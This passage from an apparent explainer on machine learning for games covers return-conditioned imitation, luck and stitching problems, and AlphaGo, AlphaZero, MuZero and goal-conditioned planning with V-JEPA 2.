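Cloning only the won games gives the learner the same signal as asking for a win, and in the heap game both methods led to the same policy. Chen and colleagues compared the two on their own tasks. In the three-room world, a model that cloned only the successful records reached the door 95.1% of the time, matching the Decision Transformer. Cloning the top tenth of the data averaged 56.7 across the robot tasks, compared with 56.1 for the Decision Transformer and 39.5 for cloning all the data.

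The two methods perform differently when data are scarce. On Atari games, Chen and colleagues used 1% of the records of a learning agent. In Breakout, the Decision Transformer scored 267.5, on a scale where a professional player scores 100. A network trained to copy all of these records scored 138.9, and one trained to copy the best tenth scored 28.5. A network can still learn how the game works from bad games, and filtering them out loses that information. Finding the best share to keep also requires testing the trained networks in the game, which brings in more information about results.

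Kurin, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) had earlier filtered human play by final score in *The Atari Grand Challenge Dataset*. They used a website to record about 45 hours of people playing five Atari games, then trained networks on all the recordings and on only the top 50%, 25% and 5%. In Q\*bert, networks trained on all the data averaged 146 points, and those trained on the top 5% averaged 545. In Video Pinball, training on the top 25% worked best, with 24,351 points compared with 8,823 for all the data.

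Kurin and colleagues conclude that better data give better play, but their study is poor evidence that this holds for imitation. Their training used the games' rewards as well as the players' moves. Pressing buttons at random scored 30,368 in Video Pinball, more than any of the networks trained on filtered data, and random play also outscored them in Space Invaders. The top 5% of the Q\*bert data is about 33 games, which is very little to learn from.

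### Results and ratings in chess records

Standard chess files begin with a header that gives the result and often the players' ratings, followed by the moves. A language model trained on such files learns to predict moves given the result, even though no one designed it to play chess. A user can then write a header in which White wins and have the model generate the moves.

Such a request only slightly changes the choice of any single move. Suppose players choose equally often between a move that leaves a 52% chance of winning and one that leaves 50%. Given "White won", the better move's share rises only from 50% to 0.52/1.02, or 51%. A rating carries more information because it sums up many games. A predictor given a strong player's rating in the header plays as well as strong players from the first move, but no better. To play better than they do, it needs a low sampling temperature, or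 a rating higher than any in the data and the luck to extrapolate well from it.

A network that isn't given a header has to estimate the players' rating, because the estimate improves its predictions. In 2024 Adam Karvonen found such an estimate inside a network trained only to predict the next character of chess games. He subtracted the network's internal activity on weak players' games from its activity on strong players' games, then added the difference to its activity while it played. Its win rate rose by up to 2.6 times.

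The biggest gain came in games that opened with random moves. The random opening probably resembled weak play, so the network went on to predict weak moves. Karvonen's change made it predict strong ones again, which is good evidence that a predictor can represent more skill than it uses when it plays. The direction of "better" came from the ratings Karvonen used to sort the games, and subtracting the same difference makes the network play worse.

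### When the result was luck

A model conditioned on a result favors the moves that preceded it, even when the result depended on luck. Suppose a safe move always pays 5, and a gamble pays 10 one time in five and otherwise nothing. The demonstrators choose each move equally often and average 3.5. Only the gamble ever pays 10, so a model asked for 10 always gambles and earns 2 on average, less than the people it learned from. More data would not help, because the model is already correct that everyone who got 10 had gambled.

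Chess has the same problem because games can end in a draw. With a win worth 10 and a draw worth 5, the safe move could be one that always leads to a draw, and the gamble a trap that wins if the opponent falls for it and loses otherwise. A model asked for a win chooses the trap. The earlier guarantee does not apply because it covers only games with two possible results.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) prove in *You Can't Count on Luck* that the program can consistently reach a goal if, and only if, chance events occur with their normal probabilities in the records that reached it. The gamble does not meet this condition, because it always succeeds in the records that scored 10 but succeeds only one time in five in the real game. A program asked for 10 is therefore imitating players who got lucky.

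In their own example, an agent can take a certain reward of 1 or choose one of two gambles, and the data contain all three actions equally often. One of the gambles pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average. Of the records that earned exactly 1, two-thirds took the certain reward and one-third took this gamble, so asking for 1 earns

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times(-2.5) \approx -0.17$$

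Their remedy, ESPER, replaces each record's actual return with the average return of records that show similar behaviour. One network sorts the records into groups, and another predicts what the world does next from the group label. The two are trained so that the label carries information about what the player did but not about chance outcomes. In the example with 5 and 10, the gambles would form a group with an average return of 2, and the safe moves a group with an average return of 5. A user who asks for the highest available return then gets the safe move.

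They also tested ESPER on Connect Four, against an opponent who avoided the rightmost column 20% of the time. Some of the training games came from a player who always dropped pieces in that column and won whenever the opponent failed to block it. With a win worth 1 and a loss −1, ESPER averaged 0.99. The Decision Transformer did worse, though the paper reports its score as 0.2 in the text and 0.8 in the table of best results. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, ESPER succeeded 81% of the time and the Decision Transformer 57%. Training the Decision Transformer on twenty times as much 2048 data did not improve its play.

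ESPER works by reintroducing an average over many outcomes. This average is an estimate of a behaviour's value, which upside-down reinforcement learning was meant to make unnecessary.

### Results that nobody reached

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a bound that combines luck with a shortage of good examples. Let *f* be the return that the user asks for, *J* the return that a perfect predictor earns on average, and *H* the number of steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. Let ε be the largest chance that the world departs from its usual response to an action, and α the share of records that achieved *f*. If the program reduces its request as rewards arrive, then

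$$f - J \le \varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

In a world without chance, ε is zero and the user gets the return he asks for, provided that somebody in the data once got it. Even a little chance can spoil this guarantee. With ten steps, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a surprise at each step and a request that 1% of the records achieved, the bound allows a shortfall of 10.2, which is more than the largest possible return of 10. In chess, the opponent is part of the world, and people's replies are surprising far more often than 1 time in 1,000.

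A more modest request doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose that the demonstrators choose a good move 10% of the time and win 90% of those games, and otherwise choose a bad move and win 10% of those games. The best request available is "win", but it selects the good move only half the time, because half of the demonstrators' wins come from each move. The program therefore wins 50% of its games, which is far better than the demonstrators' 18% but well short of the 90% it would win by always choosing the good move.

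Even if a game involves no chance, there may be too few records. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a game that begins with a choice between two branches. On the good branch, each correct move earns a point, but the demonstrators make the correct move one time in ten. On the bad branch, a correct move earns half a point, and they make it half the time. They have a 1 in 1,000 chance of earning three points with three correct moves on the good branch and a 1 in 64 chance of earning them with six on the bad branch, so a predictor asked for three points favours the bad branch.

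Only asking for a score above the bad branch's maximum would reverse this. In a 20-step game that maximum is about 10 points, and fewer than one record in ten billion exceeds it. Methods that learn the value of each step don't need such a record, because they can calculate the rest as long as each move and its reward appear somewhere in the data.

These models also struggle to join parts of different games, which researchers call stitching. Suppose one game goes from the start to a promising position, but the player then blunders and loses. A second game begins elsewhere, reaches the same position and is won. A value function learns from the second game that the position is good, and then that the move leading to it in the first game was good. A predictor asked for a win from the start has no won game to copy, since the only game that began there was lost. Brandfonbrener and colleagues report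 that these methods can't stitch in general, even with infinite data.

Stitching is still an open problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls it "the central limitation" of Decision Transformers and covers several variants designed to overcome it. One of them, QDT, goes back to estimating values, as ESPER does. It first learns a value function, then uses it to correct the returns written in the records. Another, Elastic DT, shortens the history given to the network so that it can ignore an unpromising past.

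### A stated goal that the network doesn't use

All of this assumes that the network learns how the request should affect each action. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) reports a simple task where networks fail to learn this. Each network received a map of several separate paths leading out from one starting point. The prompt listed every link in the map in random order, then the start and the goal, which was the end of one of the paths. The network had to write out the path to the goal.

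The networks trained on 200,000 maps until they fit every one perfectly. On new maps of the same shape with *d* paths, they found the right path about one time in *d*, no better than chance. GPT-2 large, a larger network that had already trained on ordinary text, also failed, as did Mamba, which is not a transformer.

The cause is that next-token training shows the network the earlier part of the correct answer. When the network predicts the third point on a path, its input already contains the second, so it can find the link that leaves the second point and copy the other end without using the goal. This shortcut works for every point except the first one after the start, which is the only place where the network must choose between paths. To choose correctly, it has to trace the path back from the goal, but training gives it no help with the intermediate steps because the shortcut already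 predicts those points. With 10 candidate operations for each of 5 steps, there are 100,000 possible combinations, and nearly all of them do no better than chance.

Bachmann and Nagarajan confirmed this by placing the network on a randomly chosen path and letting it continue. It nearly always followed that path to the end, whether or not the goal was there. Networks trained to write the path backwards from the goal learned the task easily, because each point then has only one predecessor. Hiding the earlier points during training also worked on some of the easier maps.

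The networks were therefore capable of the solution, and the failure comes from the order of the text and the training method. It still matters for any predictor trained on text that gives the result in a header. The result of a chess game depends partly on early choices, but many later moves are easy to predict from the position alone, so a network can reach a low average loss without learning what "win" implies for the hard choices. Testing whether it has learned this requires changing the requested result and watching how it plays, as Chen and colleagues did.

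### Imitating a player who is still learning

A predictor might play better than the examples it was trained on if it imitated how a player improves. In 2022 Michael Laskin and colleagues tried this with Algorithm Distillation. They recorded reinforcement learning programs over many episodes, from clumsy early attempts to skilled play, and trained a transformer to predict each action from the whole history before it. Later actions in a learner's history tend to be better than earlier ones, so an accurate predictor should play better as its own history grows, with no change to its weights. Laskin and colleagues reported that it did so on new tasks, and that it improved in fewer attempts than the programs it had imitated.

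In this method, the original programs learned from rewards, and the transformer reads those rewards in its input history. If the method works, it shows that a predictor can copy the pursuit of reward, including how a learner finds out what earns it.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in March 2026 that this can't work for learning that continues for a long time. His example used a deep Q network, a program that learns Atari games from reward. He imagined showing a transformer a million moves by the network as it improved, then freezing the transformer's weights and letting it play on. A real deep Q network would keep improving over the next ten million moves and might find strategies it had never used before, but Byrnes expects that the transformer would not.

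Byrnes's reason is that the deep Q network improves by changing its weights millions of times, and each change builds on the ones before. The frozen transformer would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes in its temporary activity. An ideal learner that considered every possible computer program could discover the deep Q algorithm and run it, but training a transformer only searches among settings of that transformer. Byrnes says that in practice, finding out what a large learning algorithm does after millions of steps requires running those steps, and a system that runs them is no longer imitating. He accepts that a network can imitate a small number of weight updates from its context.

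He made the same point about people. A language model may imitate someone before and after a month of studying a new subject, but not the process of studying it. He predicts that a model trained on no linear algebra could not extend the subject even with a shelf of textbooks in its context. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) also observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that researchers largely treat continual learning as a problem of managing context.

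Several commenters replied that a language model can write notes to itself. A transformer performs a fixed number of sequential steps per token, but each token it writes goes back into the first layer, so the chain of steps can become as long as the text. The model might explain a new concept to itself in words that its early layers can use quickly. Byrnes answered that such notes are just another textbook, which the unchanged network must understand again for every token it produces. His opponent granted that current models are bad at this but thought reward training might teach them to write better notes. Another commenter blamed the transformer's limited depth and thought a network with a large memory it could keep updating might succeed by imitation.

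A commenter pointed to a later experiment in which an imitator's score rose faster than that of the learner it had copied. Byrnes compared this to someone who watches a friend take twenty attempts to beat a video game opponent, then does it in two. That person has learned how to beat the opponent, but not necessarily how to learn. The imitator had probably also seen the learner's later, better play, and the commenter agreed that the graph was inconclusive. As a cleaner test, Byrnes proposed ending the training records well before the learner stops improving and checking whether the imitator keeps improving past that point.

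In one reply, a commenter describes a small experiment of this kind, which trained a network to imitate a standard rule for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The training runs were 50 choices long, and the commenter reports that the network kept learning successfully up to the hundredth choice. The rule requires only a record of how often each machine was tried and what was won, which fits easily into a network's temporary activity, whereas a deep Q network's knowledge is spread over all its weights. The example shows that a frozen network can imitate learning when there is little to remember, which is compatible with Byrnes's claim about learning that takes millions of steps.

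## Go programs before and after they were trained on wins

Asking a predictor for a win improves its play once, but further improvement takes new games with new results. Google DeepMind's Go programs show how much play can improve this way. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. DeepMind first trained a network to predict human moves, then trained the same network to win.

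### From predicting moves to winning games

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, first used behavioural cloning to train a network to predict a human player's next move. The training and test data came from 29.4 million positions in 160,000 games played on the online server KGS by strong amateurs, ranked 6 to 9 dan. The network predicted the move correctly in 57.0% of the test positions, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result from another group.

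Versions that predicted better also played better. A larger version with a prediction accuracy of 55.9% won 67% of its games against one with 55.4%. This is consistent with the proof that a clone can't outplay its best demonstrator, because a clone weaker than its demonstrators gets stronger by copying them more closely.

The next stage was self-play, in which a program plays against versions of itself. Let *p*(*a*|*s*) be the probability that the network gives to move *a* in position *s*, and let θ be its weights. In cloning, each human move changes the weights in the direction

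$$\Delta\theta \propto \frac{\partial \log p(a \mid s)}{\partial\theta}$$

which makes that move more likely. In self-play, the program chose the moves itself, and after each game it changed the weights by

$$\Delta\theta \propto z\,\frac{\partial \log p(a \mid s)}{\partial\theta}$$

where *z* is +1 if the player who made the move won and −1 if that player lost. Moves from won games become more likely and moves from lost games less likely. A good move in a lost game also becomes less likely, but over many games good moves appear more often on the winning side.

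Cloning had taken about three weeks. After one day of self-play, or 1.28 million games, the new network won more than 80% of its games against the clone it had started from. Neither network searched ahead. Some of this gain may come from choosing the clone's most likely moves more often, which a low sampling temperature would also do. Silver and colleagues suggest that people choose among a range of promising moves, whereas reward training concentrates on the single best one. A match against the clone playing only its most likely move would separate this effect from other improvements.

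The new network also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that searches ahead and ranks at 2 dan on KGS. Earlier networks that had learned only to copy human moves won 11% against Pachi, but they differed from the new network in other ways too, so this comparison overstates the effect of training on wins. An 85% score corresponds to a lead of about 300 rating points, and one dan rank is roughly 230 points. This gives a rough estimate of 3 dan for the new network, which is still weaker than the people whose games it had first copied.

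The complete program, AlphaGo, added a search and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none in October 2015. To suggest moves, the search used the network trained to imitate human players, because it worked better there than the stronger network trained on wins. To judge positions, it used another network that predicted the winner, along with quick simulated games.

Human games were poor training data for that second network because the 160,000 games contain only 160,000 results, each shared by about 180 positions. A network trained on them memorised the games, with an error of 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. Silver and colleagues then generated 30 million positions by self-play, each from a different game. Training on these gave an error of 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

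### Why results allow repeated gains

Lowering the temperature can improve a clone only until it always plays the move it predicts as most likely. Training on game results can keep improving a player, and the policy improvement theorem explains why.

Let *V*<sub>π</sub>(*s*) be the chance of winning from position *s* when a program follows policy π. Let *q*<sub>π</sub>(*s*, *a*) be its chance if it plays *a* now and follows π afterwards. As the study notes *Policy Improvement Theorem (Sutton & Barto)* (2021) set it out, the theorem concerns a new policy π′ that satisfies

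$$q_\pi(s, \pi'(s)) \ge V_\pi(s) \quad\text{for every } s$$

The new policy is then at least as good as the old one from every position, and it is strictly better wherever this inequality is strict. This result applies to playing the whole game with the new policy, even though the inequality only concerns making one new move and then returning to the old policy.

To prove it for a game that someone wins or loses at the end, let the program follow π′ from *s*₀. Call the later positions where it has to move *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, up to the finished game *s*<sub>T</sub>, whose value is simply the result. Then

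$$V_\pi(s_0) \le q_\pi(s_0,\pi'(s_0)) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[V_\pi(s_1)] \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[V_\pi(s_2)] \le \dots \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[V_\pi(s_T)] = V_{\pi'}(s_0)$$

Each step replaces one more old move with a new one without lowering the chance of winning, until every move in the game is new.

The proof also works if π′ chooses its moves at random, as long as its average *q* is at least *V* in every position. A perfect predictor conditioned on a win meets this condition because its gain for a single decision is never negative, so the gain carries over to whole games.

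After a second round of training, the program can find moves that it could not find after the first. Suppose that a quiet move wins half the time, while a sacrifice wins only if the program then finds one particular follow-up, which it does 10% of the time. The first round therefore trains the program to prefer the quiet move. But that round also trains it to play the right follow-up after the sacrifice. The sacrifice now wins every time, so the next round trains the program to choose it. For this to happen, the program has to estimate its chances again from new results after the first round.

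The theorem assumes exact values and a fixed opponent, but a network only estimates values, and in self-play the opponent changes. Successive versions of a program could cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, with each version beating the last one but losing to an older one. Silver and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing each opponent at random from a pool of earlier versions.

### One cycle of AlphaGo Zero

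*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. Its single network takes a position and outputs a probability *p* for each move and an estimate *v* of who will win. The network started with random weights and improved by repeating a training cycle.

1. Search: in each position, the program runs 1,600 simulations. They favour moves that have led to high values of *v* so far, and moves that the network considers likely but few simulations have tried. A simulation stops at a new position, which the network evaluates, or at a finished game, which the program scores by the rules. The share of simulations that went through a move becomes its search probability π(*a*).

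2. Play: the program plays a game against itself, using the search to choose every move. Near the start it draws moves at random according to the search probabilities, which adds variety, and later it takes the most visited move.

3. Scoring: the rules determine the winner, which gives *z* = +1 or −1 for each position, depending on whose turn it was.

4. Retraining: the program adjusts the network to reduce

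$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a) + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where the last term only keeps the weights small.

5. Selection: the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far and replaces it if it wins more than 55% of them.

Information about winning enters when a simulation reaches a finished game, when *z* corrects *v*, and when the match decides which network to keep.

Suppose the network gives a move a 10% probability, but the positions after it look good, so 60% of the simulations go through it. Retraining raises the 10% towards 60%, and the next search starts from the improved probabilities.

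The middle term of the loss is the behavioural cloning loss, which here trains the network to copy the search. AlphaGo Zero therefore learns its move probabilities purely by prediction. It can keep improving because the search gets better in every round, and the search plays better than the network alone because it uses values learned from game results. If every position had the same value, the search would spread its simulations roughly in proportion to *p*. The training targets would then be close to the network's own probabilities, and it would learn almost nothing from them.

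### Predicting professionals less well and playing better

For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network with the same architecture as the self-play network on human games from KGS. It predicted 54.3% of moves in a separate set of professional games. The self-play network predicted 49.0% after three days of training, but it had become the stronger player within the first 24 hours. It also rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later favored variations that were new to them.

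This is a real example of the conflict described earlier between accurate prediction and strong play. If AlphaGo Zero chooses a better move than the one professionals usually play, that counts as a prediction error. But stronger play doesn't always mean less accurate prediction. A larger network trained by self-play for 40 days was stronger still and predicted 51.3% of the professional moves.

The human-trained player also had information about winning, because its network learned to predict the winners of the human games as well as the moves. That part of the loss had a weight of only 0.01, to prevent memorisation. (According to the paper's text, the human-trained network predicted the results of professional games better, but the paper's table gives it the larger error, 0.207 against 0.177.) Both players also used a search. The experiment therefore compares two sources of moves and results,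 rather than training with and without information about winning.

Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength also came from searching during the game. The larger version was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it played its network's most likely move without searching. The program that beat Fan Hui was rated 3,144, so the network alone was almost as strong as that full program.

AlphaGo Master used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but was first trained on human games, and it lost to Zero by 11 games to 89. This fits Sutton's view that learning from experience eventually outperforms relying on human knowledge. However, Master also used hand-designed features, so the match can't show that training on human games made it weaker.

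### A learned model built around the result

AlphaGo Zero's programmers had given it the rules, so it could simulate moves exactly. Its successor MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2020, learned its own transition model. One part of the model turns the current position into a list of numbers, and another takes that list and a move and produces the next list, without predicting what the board will look like. A third part computes a policy and a value from each list.

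During training, the program runs this model along moves it actually made. It adjusts all the model's parts together so that the predicted policies match the search's choices and the predicted values match the results. In video games, where players score points during play, the model also learns to predict each reward. MuZero matched the strength of AlphaZero, a version of AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess and the Japanese game shogi.

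These targets determine what information the model keeps. In the heap game, a model of this kind could keep only the remainder when the number of counters is divided by 3, because the winner under best play and the right move depend only on that remainder. Without the targets, the lists would not have to represent anything, and a model that produced the same list for every position would still be consistent. A model trained to predict the next board instead would be an ordinary transition model, with no basis for ranking the boards.

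### StarCraft before and after reward training

DeepMind's AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a video game in which players build armies and fight in real time. Oriol Vinyals and colleagues reported in 2019 that after imitation training, AlphaStar had an average rating of 3,699, higher than 84% of ranked human players. Reward training raised its rating to between 5,835 and 6,275, depending on which of the game's three races it played, which placed it above 99.8% of ranked players.

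The imitation stage already carried some information about winning, because its training games came from players above a minimum rating, and the last part of the stage used only games won by very strong players. The reward stage also penalised the program for straying too far from the policy it had learned by imitation. The increase of more than 2,000 points therefore measures what reward training added to a program that had already learned to imitate players chosen for their skill.

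### Copying Stockfish's moves or its judgements

Ruoss and colleagues compared prediction targets without letting any network play games during training. They took positions from a million human chess games and trained small networks of the same kind on three types of label from Stockfish. The first network learned to predict Stockfish's best move, the second the chance of winning from a position, and the third the chance of winning after each legal move. The table shows how many puzzles each network solved and how far its rating exceeded the first network's.

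| What the network predicts | Puzzles solved | Lead, same number of games | Lead, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best move | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of winning from the position | 77.5% | 257 | 264 |
| Chance of winning after each move | 83.3% | 492 | 252 |

A million games provide about 55 million positions but 1.6 billion pairs of a position and a legal move, so the third network originally had about 30 times as much data as the others. When Ruoss and colleagues gave every network 40 million examples, the third network no longer outperformed the second. It still led the move copier by about 250 points, which is equivalent to scoring about 81% in a match.

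They think the move copier did worse because its labels contain less information. If three moves have winning chances of 60%, 59% and 5%, the label is just the first move, and the other two count as equally wrong. They suspect that training on Stockfish's probabilities for all the moves would close most of the gap.

The value networks also do more computation in play, because they evaluate every legal move, typically about 30, while the move copier runs once. AlphaZero shows a similar difference. Without its search, its rating was 1777 when it played the move its network gave the highest probability, and 1992 when it compared the network's values for the possible moves.

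All of these labels carry a goal signal, even the "best move", which is the move Stockfish gives the highest chance of winning. The experiment therefore measures how much more a network learns when its labels contain more of Stockfish's judgement. Ruoss and colleagues think this kind of training is unlikely to produce a network much stronger than Stockfish.

### Separating the result from the extra data

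Training on wins also changes the training data. The 2016 network played eight times as many games against itself as there were human games in its data, and it practised in positions its own moves had produced. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. Perhaps these programs improved because they had more data, or data better suited to their weaknesses, and the game results contributed little.

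For the 2016 network, a short calculation answers most of this objection. Suppose that *z* were +1 after every game, whoever won. The average update in a position would then be

$$\sum_a p(a \mid s)\,\frac{\partial \log p(a \mid s)}{\partial\theta} = \frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\sum_a p(a \mid s) = 0$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. A network that copies its own moves has no reason to change on average, however many games it plays. The extra games could improve it only because they came with results. The results needed the extra games as well, since a value network that learned from the human results alone mostly memorised them.

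The heap game completely isolates the effect of the results, because swapping the winners leaves every recorded move unchanged. In random games under normal play, the player to move from 5 counters wins 75% of the time after taking two and 37.5% after taking one. Choosing the move with the higher chance of winning at every heap size gives perfect play for all heaps of up to 8 counters. With the winners swapped, the chances at 5 counters become 25% after taking two and 62.5% after taking one, and the same procedure gives perfect misère play.

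AlphaGo Zero shows that self-play training with game results can produce superhuman play. But comparing it with the network trained on human games doesn't show how much of its advantage came from the results and how much from the larger supply of games. The human-trained network might have done better with millions more games, or if its training had given more weight to their results.

### How far the pursuit of winning extends

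AlphaGo passes one version of the test for pursuit, in which it must win from a worse starting position. When Silver and colleagues gave its opponents four free moves at the start of each game, AlphaGo still won 77% of games against Crazy Stone, one of the strongest commercial programs at the time, and 99% against Pachi.

The program's goal was also specifically to win, and training gave it no reason to prefer a large margin, because *z* records only who won. This might not be clear from its games alone.

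A program trained on information about winning can still play worse in unfamiliar positions. One of the networks that Ruoss and colleagues trained on Stockfish's estimates had a rating of 2054 in ordinary chess but only 1539 in Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions. The researchers think the new positions were too different from those in its training data.

Self-play with real wins and losses still leaves weaknesses in a program's play. In 2022 Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, a superhuman Go program that learned by self-play. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although it played Go badly by ordinary standards. Its most successful strategy was to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then capture the ring when KataGo didn't respond to the threat. KataGo had apparently not learned to defend against this in self-play, and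 strong human players have since beaten it the same way without a computer's help.

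## Transition models that are given a goal only when they act

The Go programs learned from the results of their games, and even MuZero used who won to shape its transition model. A program that learns only which state follows each action is a more literal case of learning without a notion of winning. It gets a goal only when it has to act. It can pursue that goal effectively, but it will also pursue the opposite goal if given that instead.

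### How a planner picks a move

A planner uses its transition model in a repeating loop.

1. It proposes sequences of actions, either all the possible ones or a random sample.
2. It rolls each sequence forward. The model predicts the state after the first action, then takes that prediction as the starting point for the second action, and so on.
3. It scores the states in which the sequences end.
4. It carries out the first action of the sequence with the best score.
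5. It observes the state that really follows and starts again.

The system receives information about winning only at step 3. In the counter game with 5 counters, the transition model is enough to work out which endings a player can force. The table shows this for each first move and each reply.

| Player takes | Opponent takes | Counters left | Can the player force taking the last counter? | Can the player force the opponent to take it? |
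|---|---|---|---|---|
| two | one | 2 | yes | yes |
| two | two | 1 | yes | no |
| one | one | 3 | no | yes |
| one | two | 2 | yes | yes |

The table is the same whichever ending counts as a win. It also shows why the planner switches moves when someone reverses the scoring rule. Taking two counters lets the planner take the last one whatever the opponent does, while taking one lets it force the opponent to take the last one.

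This planner prepares for every legal reply. A planner could instead learn the opponent's replies from recorded games and treat them as part of the world. If the people in those games wanted to win, the transition model would contain information about winning from their replies.

Planners do well on the test for pursuit. If a tester forbids the usual winning move, the planner searches the remaining moves and finds another winning move if one exists. In a long game like chess, however, it can't simulate every sequence of moves to the end, so it has to score unfinished positions. That requires a value function, and learning one requires a goal signal.

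### Exploring before anyone names a goal

A transition model can be used for any later goal only if its training data cover the relevant states. For example, perfect players under normal play never take one counter from 5, so records of their games don't include the move that wins under misère play.

In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) worked out how much data a learner needs to prepare for every possible goal. Their learner explores a world with *S* states and *A* actions, in episodes of *H* steps, without seeing any reward. It then loses access to the world and receives a reward function, which an adversary may have chosen. Using only its records, it has to compute a policy whose expected total reward is close to the best possible.

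To gather good records, the program takes each state and each time step in turn and gives itself a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then learns to get there. The program mixes all the resulting policies, adds random actions at the target states, and records what happens. From these records it estimates each transition probability by counting:

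$$\hat P(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{N(s,a,s')}{N(s,a)}$$

where *N* is the number of times that each combination occurred. "Reward-free" therefore means free of rewards from the task. The program does reward itself while exploring, but it targets won and lost positions alike. (The next section covers agents that explore by seeking surprises.)

Some states are so hard to reach that the program can't learn about them, but they also have little effect on the total reward. Suppose no policy reaches a given state at a given step with probability above δ. There are at most *SH* such combinations, and each can affect the total reward by at most *H* when it occurs, so ignoring them all lowers the expected total reward by at most *SH*²δ. Jin and colleagues set δ to ε/(2*SH*²), which limits this loss to ε/2.

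With enough data, the learned model predicts the total reward of every policy to within ε, for every reward function. Suppose the planner finds a policy within ε of the best one according to the model. The model's estimate may be ε too low for the truly best policy and ε too high for the chosen one, so the chosen policy is at most 3ε worse than the best. The same set of records is therefore enough to plan for a win, a loss or a draw.

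Ignoring logarithms and smaller terms, the number of episodes that their program needs is of the order of

$$\frac{H^5S^2A}{\varepsilon^2}$$

and they prove that no program can need fewer than the order of *H*²*S*²*A*/ε². A learner that knows the reward in advance needs only about *H*²*SA*/ε². Not knowing the goal thus multiplies the data requirement by roughly the number of states. The extra factor arises because a later reward might distinguish between any of the *S* states that could come next, so the learner has to know the whole distribution.

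*Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists later algorithms that need an amount of data that depends less on the length of the episodes but still grows roughly with the square of the number of states, *S*. It also describes a method for cases where the later goal will be one of *N* rewards. This method replaces the extra factor of *S* with log *N*, so preparing for a few possible goals takes much less data than preparing for all of them. All these results concern worlds small enough for a program to visit and count the states, which rules out chess.

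### Policies prepared for every goal

Planning from scratch for each new goal can take a lot of computation. In 2021 Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier proposed forward-backward representations, a method that does most of this computation before anyone specifies a goal.

Their method predicts how often each state will come up. In the random counter games of the last section, a player facing 5 counters got the last one 75% of the time after taking two and 37.5% of the time after taking one. If the last counter is worth +1 to the player who takes it and −1 to the other, the two moves are worth 0.5 and −0.25. Swapping the rewards changes these values to −0.5 and 0.25. The same predicted frequencies give the values under both rules, without rolling the model forward again.

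However, these frequencies depend on how the player moves later, and the best way to move later depends on the goal. Touati and Ollivier therefore train a whole family of policies π<sub>z</sub>, one for each list of numbers *z*. Let *M* be the expected number of future visits to state *s′*, with later visits counting for less, and let ρ(*s′*) be how common that state is in the data. Two networks, *F* and *B*, learn to satisfy

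$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s') \approx F(s,a,z)\cdot B(s')\,\rho(s')$$

and the policy π<sub>z</sub> takes the action with the highest *F*(*s*, *a*, *z*) · *z*. Training uses recorded transitions and randomly drawn values of *z*, with no reward.

When someone supplies a reward *r*, the program computes

$$z_r = \sum_{s'} \rho(s')\,r(s')\,B(s')$$

The value of an action is the number of visits to each state times the reward there, summed over all states. This sum equals *F*(*s*, *a*, *z<sub>r</sub>*) · *z<sub>r</sub>*, which the policy for *z<sub>r</sub>* maximises. No action in any state therefore has a higher value than the one the policy chooses, so the policy is optimal if the networks are exact. In practice the networks are approximations, and the policy gets worse as their errors grow.

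Reversing the reward changes *z<sub>r</sub>* to −*z<sub>r</sub>*, which selects the policy for losing. The trained networks contain both policies, and only the reward supplied after training determines which one the program follows.

### A robot arm that is shown a picture

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) tried this kind of planning on real robot arms. They first trained a network on over a million hours of internet video to predict a compressed representation of the hidden parts of each clip. Because the network doesn't have to predict pixels, it can ignore unpredictable details such as the position of every leaf on a tree.

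They then froze this network and trained a second one, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people operated by remote control. The second network predicts the representation of the next frame from the current frame, the arm's position and its next movement. The recordings included failures and successes, and the training used no rewards and no labels for the task or its success.

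A person sets the goal by providing a photograph of the desired result. The planner looks for movements *a*₁ to *a<sub>T</sub>* that minimise

$$\lVert P(a_1,\dots,a_T;\, s, z) - z_g \rVert_1$$

where *P* is the predicted representation after those movements, *s* is the arm's current position, *z* represents the current camera image and *z<sub>g</sub>* represents the photograph. It samples movements at random, keeps those that come closest to the goal, draws new samples around them and repeats this several times. The arm then makes the first movement and the planner starts again from the new camera image.

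Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2-AC in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data, and ran each task ten times in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a behavioural clone that also receives a goal image. Octo had already learned from over a million robot recordings, and they trained it further on the full data set from which V-JEPA 2-AC's 62 hours of robot data came.

| Task | Planning with V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
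|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

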